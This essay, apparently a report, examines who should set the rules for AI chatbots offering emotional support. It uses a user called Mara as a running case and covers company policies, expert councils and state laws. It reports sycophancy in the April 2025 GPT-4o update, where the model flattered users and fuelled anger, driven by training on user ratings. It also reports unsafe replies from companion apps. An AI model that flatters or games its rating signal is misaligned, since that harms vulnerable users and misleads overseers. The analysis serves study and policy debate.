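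The company also sees far more conversations than anyone else. A therapist knows a few dozen clients well, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. OpenAI can look for patterns as rare as heightened emotional attachment, which it estimates appears in 0.03% of messages, and it can change the model and compare replies before and after. But it sees only messages, so it would know that Mara came back the next night but not whether she had spoken to her sister. Outsiders can't repeat its counts, and OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in method can change the figures a lot.

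Another argument for developer policy is that it would be odd to hold a company liable for what its model tells people while denying it any control over those responses. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes how a California court combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, with more expected.

However, people sue over only some of the harms a chatbot can cause. Parents can sue over a death, but nobody is likely to sue because a chatbot mentioned counselling once too often and their daughter stopped writing to it, or because it agreed with one sister for a year and the two grew apart. A company that lets its lawyers set the policy will give too much weight to the harms people sue over, which in Mara's case favours the reply that includes a referral.

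### Money, sudden changes and no appeal

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, opens with three goals. The third is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. Listing this openly is better than hiding it. OpenAI says the goals should help settle ambiguous cases, though they are not direct instructions to the model. So where the rules are unclear about someone like Mara, the company's legal and reputational risk may help decide how the model responds.

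OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment depends on what counts as "non-beneficial", and a company that sells subscriptions gets to judge whether Mara's nightly hour was good for her. The commitment should cover time like that spent in the steering-vector trial, where attachment grew without any measurable benefit. To hold OpenAI to it, an outsider would need a test that separates beneficial from non-beneficial time.

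Competition between developers may not lead to better emotional support. OpenAI gives the developers who build on its models wide latitude, trusting that any who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That is a reasonable check on overprotective developers, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between versions of a chatbot, over half picked the one that affirmed their views. If that holds outside the laboratory, a developer whose chatbot questions Mara will lose users to one whose chatbot agrees with her.

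Users also have little say when the rules change. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. The company collects feedback from the public, but Mara has no vote and nobody to appeal to. She can complain or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Leaving is harder if she has confided in the chatbot every night for months than if she uses it for recipes, so a bad policy does the most harm to the people least able to leave.

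A company that lets people rely on its product for emotional support, and earns money while they do, owes them at least notice of changes and a reason for them. Companies can fairly reply that nobody has a right to the same product for ever and that restaurants change their menus without a vote, but such a company has taken on more responsibility than a restaurant has.

### What three companies have written down

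The Model Spec assigns every rule a level of authority. Root rules are fixed, while OpenAI can vary system rules. The developer's instructions rank next, followed by the user's, and then by guidelines that context alone is enough to override. When instructions conflict, the one with the higher level of authority applies.

The October 2025 version placed its rules on emotional support at two levels. General guidance on mental health conversations was at user level, where an explicit request can change it. The model should acknowledge feelings, avoid judging or diagnosing, gently suggest further support when appropriate, and never change the subject or quit. One sample reply to a suicidal user counted as a violation because it opened with "I am not a therapist" and went straight to a hotline. Psychiatrist C, who wanted every reply to include an explicit reminder of the AI's limits, might have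 approved of that opening.

A rule called "Respect real-world ties" was set at root level, so users could not switch it off. It allowed the model to support someone who saw it as a companion, but not to enter any relationship that undermined the person's "capacity or desire" for human ones. In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends. In the approved reply, the model says a short break can be fine and asks whether the friends know how the user feels. In the rejected reply, it agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me".

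OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the levels of authority fundamentally unchanged and the versions similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that OpenAI cut passages on kindness and loving humanity as matters of style.

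One passage he quotes is about the gap between momentary and reflective preferences. The model should consider both what the user seems to want now and how they might respond to new information or time to think. If someone might later regret sending an angry email, for instance, the model can raise that possibility. But it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made, because a company could then pass off its own guess as the user's reflective preference.

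Mara has explicitly asked for an ally. Newsroom America reports that users may ask for a particular perspective, though the model should not adopt one just because it guesses they would like it. So the chatbot can argue her side. Under the 2025 rules it can also leave out the suggestion of therapy, since she was allowed to switch that off. It still can't claim to know why her sister cancelled. The root rule, which her request can't waive, also applies, because Mara talks to nobody else and telling her that her sister doesn't care about her would push her further from people. A reply within these rules might be: "Cancelling twice is rotten, and I'm with you tonight. If you want to tell her how it felt, I can help you find the words."

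Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

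Anthropic lets users ask Claude to stop its default of suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. This fits Mara's case almost exactly. The constitution also sets a high standard of honesty and rules out even white lies. So Claude should drop the subject of therapy and should not claim to know the sister's motive. But Claude must judge whether "you're the only one I talk to" counts as a sign of risk, so the answer is hard for Mara to predict.

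The companies differ more clearly over the widower who chose to spend his evenings with a companion app. Under Anthropic's test, his choice is acceptable if he would stand by it after thinking it over, and he has already thought it over. OpenAI's 2025 rule protected human relationships whatever the user thought of them, so his consent made no difference if the conversations reduced his wish for human company. Anthropic's test is more respectful of him, but it requires a model to judge mid-conversation what he would endorse, and the model could easily take a lonely man's fondness for the app as considered approval.

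*Building a Companion* (Berlinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses documents written by and for the team behind ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone. The team's principles include supporting the user's goals and relationships, preventing overdependence on the robot, and authenticity in how the robot presents itself. Mara isn't the customer ElliQ was designed for, but a robot built on these principles would help her reconcile with her sister, if she wants that, and wouldn't pretend to be hurt on her behalf. The principles are too general to determine whether it should question her or suggest she ring a friend. They also provide little evidence about apps that sell romance, whose makers have more to lose from discouraging attachment.

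In their policy documents, three different companies agree that a model should comfort people without cutting them off from others. They disagree more about who may set these aims aside than about the aims themselves. A model may not always follow its company's document, however. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes model behaviour as a mix of deliberate design decisions and how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways.

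### How OpenAI made reliance a training target

OpenAI's October 2025 retraining shows how a company applies a principle to its model's replies. The company's definition of emotional reliance excludes healthy engagement and includes signs such as an exclusive attachment that detracts from the rest of the user's life.

OpenAI followed five steps. It first mapped the kinds of harm that might occur, then began measuring them with tests, data from real conversations and user research. Next it reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts. It then retrained the model and changed the product, and finally measured again and repeated the work where needed. It also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies in each kind of conversation.

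Clinicians wrote model answers and rated replies, so they influenced more than the third step. But OpenAI had chosen the problem before it asked them to review the definition. Users contributed data, but none of the company's steps includes asking people who are attached to ChatGPT whether they think the attachment is a problem.

The retrained model scored 97% on OpenAI's own test of reliance, and clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o on 507 replies found 42% fewer undesired answers. These figures are hard to reconcile. If only 3% of the new model's answers were undesired, a 42% reduction would put GPT-4o's rate at about 5%, which is remarkably low for conversations picked because they were hard. The clinicians were probably stricter than the automated test, unless they saw much easier conversations.

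OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user and explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace them. It also says that real people can surprise and challenge the user, who deserves connection with others too. Then it asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better.

The reply is kind and doesn't mention therapy, but the user has only stated a preference. Their message doesn't show the neglected friend or missed obligation that the definition describes. The user might be shy or live with people who treat them badly. The closing question could have brought that out, but it comes after the statement about what the user deserves. "You deserve connection" also reflects the objective list theorists' view of friendship. Many people would agree with it, but it is still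 OpenAI's view of a good life, and the user didn't ask for it.

Mara's remark comes closer to the definition, because "the only one" suggests exclusive attachment. A reply on the same pattern would tell her at one in the morning that real people can surprise you, just after her sister has surprised her. Beginning with the question would be better.

### The update that agreed with everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

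OpenAI had made several changes that each looked useful alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple sum shows how that can happen. Let r be a reply's score from the main reward model, u its score from user ratings, and w the weight on those ratings. Training then favours the reply with the larger

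R = r + w·u.

Suppose the questioning reply to Mara scores 0.3 points higher in the main model, while the agreeing reply scores 0.5 points higher in user ratings. The questioning reply ranks first as long as w, the weight on user ratings, is below 0.6. Above that, the agreeing reply ranks first, even though none of the scores have changed. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't tell whether a new signal is safe just by checking that it contains useful information.

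OpenAI had some warning before the launch, because a few expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off. But its routine tests looked good, and so did trials with a small share of users. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against these favourable results. It launched the model, giving users' momentary preferences, which it had chosen to measure, more weight than its testers' doubts.

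Afterwards, users led the complaints and got the update withdrawn by posting examples of its absurd praise, so their ratings don't show that they want flattery. A thumbs-up rates one reply, and often comes from someone who has just been told they are right. The complaints were about a pattern, which people could see only after several replies or by comparing notes. A measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Ratings can still be informative, but they are a poor target for a system that can learn to please.

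OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Both changes are improvements, but they depend on the company to enforce them. Public criticism worked as a check because the flattery was ridiculous, and users would have no such examples to post if a shift were as small as the ones Chi and colleagues measured.

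### Losing GPT-4o

GPT-4o was still warm after the rollback, and many people loved it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most users' menus without warning. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers all 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten thematic categories. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. More than half fitted none of the categories.

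Some of the posts read as if someone had died. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Other users had built businesses around the model's habits. People in both groups objected to having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai then tested whether losing the choice was linked to a particular kind of protest. A program searched the posts for words about lost choice, rights and consent, and grief and friendship. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among posts with the harshest words, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used the language of rights. Talk of grief and friendship showed no clear link with lost choice.

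That last figure comes from 31 posts, so it represents at most 16 people. The margins of error are also calculated as if each post were independent, although the average account wrote nearly four. The word "forced" is already close to the language of rights, so part of the link may reflect vocabulary. Lai describes the result only as an association. The quotations are better evidence than the percentages. They show that at least some people were angry about how OpenAI had made the change as well as about what they had lost.

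The people behind those 381 accounts complained that the company had ended something important to them without asking. They don't represent hundreds of millions of users and didn't claim to, but their complaint doesn't depend on most users agreeing.

Users got GPT-4o back in August by protesting publicly, and it probably helped that many of them paid for the service. Their win was smaller than it seemed, because by the autumn OpenAI's router could switch a distressed person who had selected GPT-4o to a different model. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort were the most likely to lose it again mid-conversation.

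OpenAI had a reason to prefer the retrained GPT-5 to GPT-4o. Clinicians judged that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and reliance on AI. Users still mourned GPT-4o. Both judgements could be sound, since the clinicians were assessing difficult conversations and most of these users were remembering ordinary ones. A company that could offer only one model would have to weigh the risk of rare, severe harm against the comfort users commonly get.

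In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with about two weeks' notice. It pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because it counts all users even though only paying customers could select GPT-4o. On a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could also be several hundred thousand people. The company's values prevailed because it controls which models users can choose.

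It had a precedent to learn from in the companion app Replika, whose makers removed erotic role-play in February 2023. That same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italian users' data. Earlier research that Lai reviews found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal. In March the company restored the feature only for people who had joined before February.

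That compromise separates two questions that OpenAI treated as one. A company may have good reason to stop offering a kind of relationship to new users and still owe something to people it invited into one. Continuing a dangerous relationship would not be kind to them, but when the danger is modest or uncertain, they have a fair claim to a gentler ending. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Carrying parts over may not satisfy someone who thinks that Rui *is* GPT-4o, but OpenAI could easily have provided an archive and a proper goodbye.

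### Advisers without a veto

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers on wellbeing. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Altman justified this with the principle of treating adults like adults, an argument from user autonomy.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising the company, asking questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added that it remains responsible for its own decisions, which means that it accepts blame for them and that the council can't block them.

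That role soon proved limited. OpenAI missed the December date, and in March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the council had unanimously opposed the planned "adult mode". Members worried about emotional dependence and about minors gaining access. OpenAI still planned to go ahead at that point. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

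So the council got the outcome it wanted, at least then, but it isn't clear that its advice was the reason. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, which gave it other reasons to hesitate. OpenAI itself decided to shelve the plan, and it could reverse that decision without asking the council again.

Unanimous advice from experts deserves an answer, but that doesn't mean the council should have had a veto. Adults buy erotica legally in many places, and a panel chosen for its knowledge of wellbeing has no special authority over what they may read. The council's objections about dependence and age checks were stronger, because those are partly questions of fact. OpenAI could have published the advice with its reply. Instead, the public learned of the disagreement from a newspaper, and users who wanted the feature never had a chance to dispute the objections.

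### Different values for teenagers

OpenAI has never extended its principle of treating adults like adults to all users. In September 2025, Altman wrote that the company's commitments to safety, freedom and privacy conflict, and that it would put safety first for teenagers. OpenAI has since added under-18 principles to the Model Spec and counts them among the hard rules that users can't override. ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026.

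OpenAI's policies for adults and teenagers differ most clearly in who hears about a user's distress. In February 2026, OpenAI was planning a "trusted contact" feature that would let an adult choose someone in advance to be notified if the adult seemed to need more support. A teenager's notifications go to whichever parent has set up parental controls.

Most people accept more paternalism towards children, and soft paternalists can defend it by arguing that a 13-year-old's choices are less informed and more easily swayed. This defence weakens as the user gets older. If Mara were 17 and sent the same message, she would know as much about her sister as she does now. Turning 18 wouldn't help her understand why the visit fell through, but it would change which values the company applies to her.

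OpenAI also has to guess who is a teenager. It estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, and its stated policy when unsure is to apply the under-18 rules and let adults prove their age. Adults mistaken for teenagers therefore lose some freedom or privacy so that fewer children are mistaken for adults. That is defensible, but an adult who turns to a chatbot because she doesn't want to be identified may not want to send a company her documents.

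Notifying parents also carries risks. In the survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, most of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one. If a parent found out, some would be relieved, others would stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few would be in danger. When a teenager's distress is about her parents, the notification goes to the people she is in conflict with. Mina liked her chatbot because she expected it to be more accepting of her bisexuality than her parents, and notifying the parents of a younger user in her position could do serious harm.

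OpenAI consulted individual council members on which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages. The advisers had a visible effect here, perhaps because the company had already decided to notify parents and was asking how to do it. Parents' values and the company's ranking of safety over privacy prevailed, through an account type that teenagers can't change. Teenagers had no comparable say, although they know best what would make them close the app.

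## Who is entitled to decide

Knowing what helps people doesn't give anyone authority over them. Even if OpenAI has found the best possible rule for notifying parents, a 15-year-old could still fairly ask what gave the company the right to choose it.

Standing is the right to take part in a decision. Mara's sister, for example, might claim standing to help decide what a chatbot tells Mara about her. A decision procedure is legitimate if it gives those affected reason to accept its results, even ones they dislike. Some people think a chatbot's role should determine whose standards it follows, while others would leave that to a fair procedure or to elected lawmakers.

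### Standards that fit a role

People already judge each other by role, so a receptionist who asked about your marriage would seem intrusive, while a close friend who never did might seem cold. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should also follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

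Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start with a single user, whose preferences vary with context and over time. If Mara's wishes change because she learns something, an AI could follow the better informed ones. But wishes also drift, or adapt to an addictive environment. The later wishes are then no better informed than the earlier ones, and an AI can't tell from the preferences alone which to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preference training doesn't really capture what raters want for themselves. Developers ask raters whether a reply is helpful or harmless, so raters judge it as an assistant's reply, and in practice the training already aims at a standard for the assistant's role.

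For a general chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants or which of two hard options is best. It sometimes gives the person's values more weight than their immediate request, and it respects other people. It might try to dissuade someone who, out of anger, wishes harm on another person. This ideal supports something close to the questioning reply to Mara, though the chatbot would still have to work out what her values are.

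Someone also has to write the standard, and the obvious method is to add up what everyone wants. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, applied to AI, implies that a system serving n people should rank outcomes by

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ(x) is how strongly person i favours outcome x, and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The theorem assumes that the people and the AI all have preferences consistent enough to express as numbers, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. It also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Mara and her sister may well not, since the sister knows why she cancelled and Mara is guessing. And to compare Mara's relief with her sister's hurt on one scale, someone would need a moral argument that the theorem doesn't supply.

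Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore prefer standards that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, an idea they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Mara's sister could reasonably reject a rule that lets a chatbot state her motives as fact, because an unsupported claim could damage her relationship with Mara, but she would struggle to reject a rule that lets Mara complain about her. Stakeholders would negotiate only broad requirements like these, and could set different ones for a companion app and a general assistant.

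This gives the sister a standing that user ratings never do. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because people know roughly what a receptionist is for but haven't settled what a chatbot is for when someone uses it at one in the morning.

### Supplement, medicine, yoga class or doctor

One way to settle who decides is to find an existing service that the chatbot resembles. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI Mental Well-Being Support*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy and clinical care, and read more than 100 policy documents. They arrived at four comparisons by asking two questions about a tool. The first is whether it guarantees relief to people with a specific condition or only promises to make generally healthy people feel better. The second is whether its design can spoil the "active ingredient", the proven mechanism that is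 supposed to help. For example, a bad yoga teacher can spoil a good exercise more easily than a shop can spoil a sealed pill.

| If the chatbot is like | The company owes Mara | Mara answers for |
|---|---|---|
| A nutritional supplement | A proven ingredient and honest information, but no particular result | Her own choices, including overuse |
| A yoga instructor | Guidance in a proven method and honest information, but no particular result | Her own choices, including overuse |
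| An over-the-counter medicine | Safe, effective relief for a specific complaint | Her own choices, once informed |
| A primary care provider | Effective care, or a referral that works | Much less, because the provider answers for care and referral |

The experts held companies responsible even for tools that promise little. When they compared such a tool to a supplement or a yoga instructor, they worried most that it would replace clinical care or other people, and less about whether it worked. Mara's remark that she talks to nobody else therefore matters most under these two comparisons. When the experts compared a tool to a medicine, they put safety and effectiveness first. But Mara has no condition to relieve, so a medicine-like product probably isn't meant for her.

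If the chatbot were her primary care provider, the company would have to make sure she reached help, not just mention a counsellor. The purpose of a referral is also unclear, since a quarrel with a sister isn't an illness.

Her general-purpose chatbot doesn't really fit any of the four. Cooper and colleagues cite ordinary ChatGPT, used to de-stress, as an example of a tool that states no active ingredient, and none of their experts considered such tools responsible. Several compared them to social media, whose makers didn't understand why people enjoyed it and later found that anger kept them using it. Many of the clinicians wanted every tool to assess suicide risk properly and guarantee a referral, which would place part of a doctor's duty on products that promise no more than a yoga class does.

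The experts disagreed about whether large benefits for many people could justify severe harm to a few. Those with strong reservations came mainly from ethics and human-centred design. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology thought the benefits could justify the harm, and a psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a bipolar disorder drug that causes a potentially fatal skin reaction in about one in 1,000 patients. The comparison is imperfect because the nurse practitioner discusses the risk with patients, and nobody discusses it with Mara.

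The experts often disagreed along professional lines, so whoever picks the experts strongly influences the answer. Cooper and colleagues chose not to interview users because they wanted to learn about risks that users may not be able to observe yet. That choice is reasonable for mapping risks, but it makes the study a weak basis for telling Mara that overuse is her own responsibility.

### When the advertised role is not the actual one

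People may use a product for something other than the role its company advertises. For *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight mental health workers to try two apps, Wysa and Replika, in the summer of 2023. The workers included trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists and crisis line volunteers, and had under two years' experience on average. Each played the kind of client they met at work. Wysa's company described it as a "clinically validated AI". Replika's company presented it as a caring companion, though the app also had sections for panic attacks and crises.

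Wysa handled some serious problems poorly, although one would expect it to do better than Replika from these descriptions. When a social worker playing a client described being abused, Wysa suggested a grounding exercise, and it failed to recognize that another tester's character was homeless. Replika told the social worker that nobody would ever find out about their messages, although abusers often search phones. It also suggested sending selfies. Average trust scores were 42.7 for Wysa and 38.9 for Replika. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only seven complete pairs of scores, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

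Wysa's intended age was unclear too. Its makers recommended it for adults, Apple's app store listed it for ages four and up, and its website allowed 13-year-olds with a parent's permission.

Both apps have had three years to change, so these failures are weak evidence about the current versions. It was reasonable for the testers to judge Replika by the standards of therapy, even though it is a companion app, because it had a crisis section. If advertising determined the standard, a company could reduce its obligations by rewriting its app store page.

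Classifying products by what they actually do would avoid this. In *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, Dutta Roy (2026), who directs AI work at the US healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente, suggests categories from wellness journaling to therapy-like treatment. The closer a system comes to treatment, crisis response or emotional dependence, the more evidence and oversight it would need. Mara's chatbot might move up a category on nights when she has no one else to confide in. But someone would have to define the categories, so even a good account of roles doesn't settle who decides.

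### Rules for anyone, or shared power

Dutta Roy begins with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who took his own life after talking to a Character.ai persona for months. Medical ethics usually focuses on the moment when a competent patient agrees to a treatment. But Setzer had no clinician, and the company had made the important decisions, such as allowing romantic personas and optimising for session length, before any conversation that medical ethics could assess. Dutta Roy therefore turns to the political philosophers John Rawls and Danielle Allen.

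Rawls asked what principles people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. In Dutta Roy's version, you might be Setzer, his mother, an engineer or an investor. You would want some basic liberties, the right to know that you are talking to a machine, and the right to refuse. You would accept unequal benefits only if they improved the position of the worst off, which is Rawls's difference principle. Dutta Roy argues that Character.ai fails this test because the company and the typical user got the benefits while a suicidal teenager bore the burden.

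Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) supports this less directly than Dutta Roy implies. Rawls wrote the principles for a society's main institutions, not for single products. He defined the worst off as the group with the smallest share of goods such as income and opportunity, and a suicidal teenager from a wealthy family might not belong to it. Dutta Roy therefore applies Rawls's method to a new subject, which is legitimate but needs its own defence.

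People behind the veil of ignorance don't know what they will value in life, so they would be wary of a rule that protects human relationships whatever the user thinks of them. They might turn out to be the widower who is content with his companion app. They would probably forbid chatbots to present guesses about absent people as fact, because they could be Mara's sister. It is harder to say whether they would make crisis referrals compulsory. A referral might save one user and drive another away, and nobody can weigh those outcomes without knowing how often each occurs.

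According to Dutta Roy, Allen asks who held power when the rules were made. Bereaved parents testified before a US Senate committee in September 2025, but Dutta Roy calls this "testimony after harm" and says it does not amount to participation. Allen's *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023) supports the general point, arguing that an equal share in political power should not be traded away for other goods.

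The two philosophers are closer than Dutta Roy's contrast suggests. Rawls counted political liberties among the basic ones and wanted rich and poor citizens to have a roughly equal chance to use them. Both were concerned first with how a society governs itself, so anyone applying their ideas to a company and its customers has to argue that the company has power similar to a government's. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, people lost something that mattered to them and had no vote. That gives the argument some support, but users can usually leave a chatbot much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

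### Whether satisfied users have consented

In the survey by McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 92.7% of young users found AI's advice helpful. Dutta Roy thinks Allen would see this as successful domination by a product that users had no part in designing. But in the tradition Allen draws on, people are dominated when they are subject to power they can't check, whether they are happy or miserable. Whether a company dominates its users therefore depends on who controls the product, which the survey figure can't show.

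The figure doesn't show consent either. A patient might be delighted with the result of an operation they never agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that preferences adapt to what is available. Someone like Umar, who has hardly any therapists nearby, might find a chatbot very helpful compared with nothing. The figure is also an average, and Black respondents were significantly less likely to find the advice helpful.

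The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, a law on therapy, defines consent more strictly. Consent must be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. The definition covers AI in recorded therapy sessions, not chatbots like Mara's. If it did cover them, she almost certainly wouldn't count as having consented to, say, a router that changes models when she gets upset.

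Satisfied users' answers are still evidence that many people felt helped, though they don't authorise the company to decide what happens next. Critics would have quoted these users if 92.7% had found the advice useless, and a theory that counts only complaints gives users no way to speak in a product's favour.

Dutta Roy finds Allen's diagnosis more compelling, but accepts that the institutions it needs don't exist. Rawls might reply that workable rules from imperfect people are better than a legitimate process that takes decades to build, especially when adolescents are dying now. As a partial answer, Dutta Roy proposes an independent review council that would include people with lived experience, clinicians, youth advocates and representatives of underserved communities. It could delay a launch and would report publicly, neither of which OpenAI's own council can do on its own authority.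 Dutta Roy doesn't say who would appoint the members, which matters a good deal for the council's independence.

Dutta Roy also thinks Rawls and Allen would agree that benefits to many users can't justify letting the worst outcomes fall on a few who weren't heard. Most of the medical and health policy experts in Cooper and colleagues' study accepted roughly that kind of trade, at least with clear warnings. A council with both groups on it would need a rule to settle the question, and whoever wrote that rule would have considerable power.

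### What the laws require

Legislatures have already made such rules. Voters can remove legislators, and the law binds companies whether or not they agree. In three recent laws, American legislatures have used this authority in quite different ways.

An act the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2025 bans anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with conditions, note-keeping, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or engage in therapeutic communication with clients. Such communication includes emotional support or reassurance offered in a clinical or professional setting to someone in distress. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

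The Illinois act mainly enforces the clinical professions' view of who may treat people, but it doesn't enforce any clinician's view of what a good reply is. An adult in Illinois who understands the risks and wants an AI therapist can't legally buy one from a company, which is hard paternalism if the purpose is to protect that adult. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

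The act probably doesn't cover Mara's chatbot. It defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and a company can argue that a general assistant isn't provided for that purpose. A court might disagree, because "improve" is a broad word. If the company's argument succeeds, whether the law applies depends heavily on how a company presents its product, the same weakness seen with Wysa and Replika.

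California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), relies less on labels. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. The law probably covers a general assistant that Mara writes to every night. As enacted, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also publish details of a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

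These rules require honesty about what the chatbot is and reflect a widely shared concern for safety. The crisis referral is required even for the man who asked the chatbot not to send him to anyone, because the text makes no exception for him. The company and the user still decide nearly everything else. Mara already knows that she is talking to an AI and hasn't mentioned suicide, so all three replies would comply.

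New York went further in October 2026, but only for children. Its new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with under-18s, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), as well as pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Companies must also check users' ages, offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

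The ban on pretending to be a friend enforces the view, held by many parents, that a machine shouldn't play that part for a child even if the child wants it to. If Mara were 17, a reply such as "I'm with you tonight" might be legally risky. At 18 she would be outside these rules, and the company's policy and her own requests would determine how the system replied.

Levy notes that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill during her re-election campaign, so adult New Yorkers had an unusually quick chance to respond. The teenagers the bill covers couldn't vote. Umar, who lives in Nigeria, can't vote in California either, although Californian law may shape the chatbot he uses. Elections give lawmakers a better claim than a company has to set rules for their own adult citizens, but a weaker claim over everyone else the rules affect.

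Companies also influence the laws that bind them. In September 2026 California passed another chatbot law for minors, with time limits and a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. OpenAI was already notifying parents voluntarily, but it could have stopped. Making this an obligation improves accountability, even if the values hardly changed.

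### Medical devices and the FDA

Federal regulation depends on a product's purpose. According to Cooper and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration classifies systems intended to diagnose or treat mental illness as medical devices and regulates them strictly. The Federal Trade Commission oversees wellbeing tools much more lightly, as consumer technology.

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency. Because the discussion was about medical devices, even a strict standard for them wouldn't automatically apply to a general assistant that makes no medical claims.

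A company can face a much harder test because it accepts a clinical role. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that once operated in over 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the shutdown partly to the FDA not having worked out how to regulate such a system, and partly to competition from language model tools that never sought approval.

### Rules that take support away

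The most serious objection to strict rules is that they can remove the only support someone has. A ban on AI therapy doesn't provide more human therapists, and some people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues used no support except AI. Companies can also leave a market rather than comply, as Dutta Roy suggests the AI therapy company Slingshot did in the UK.

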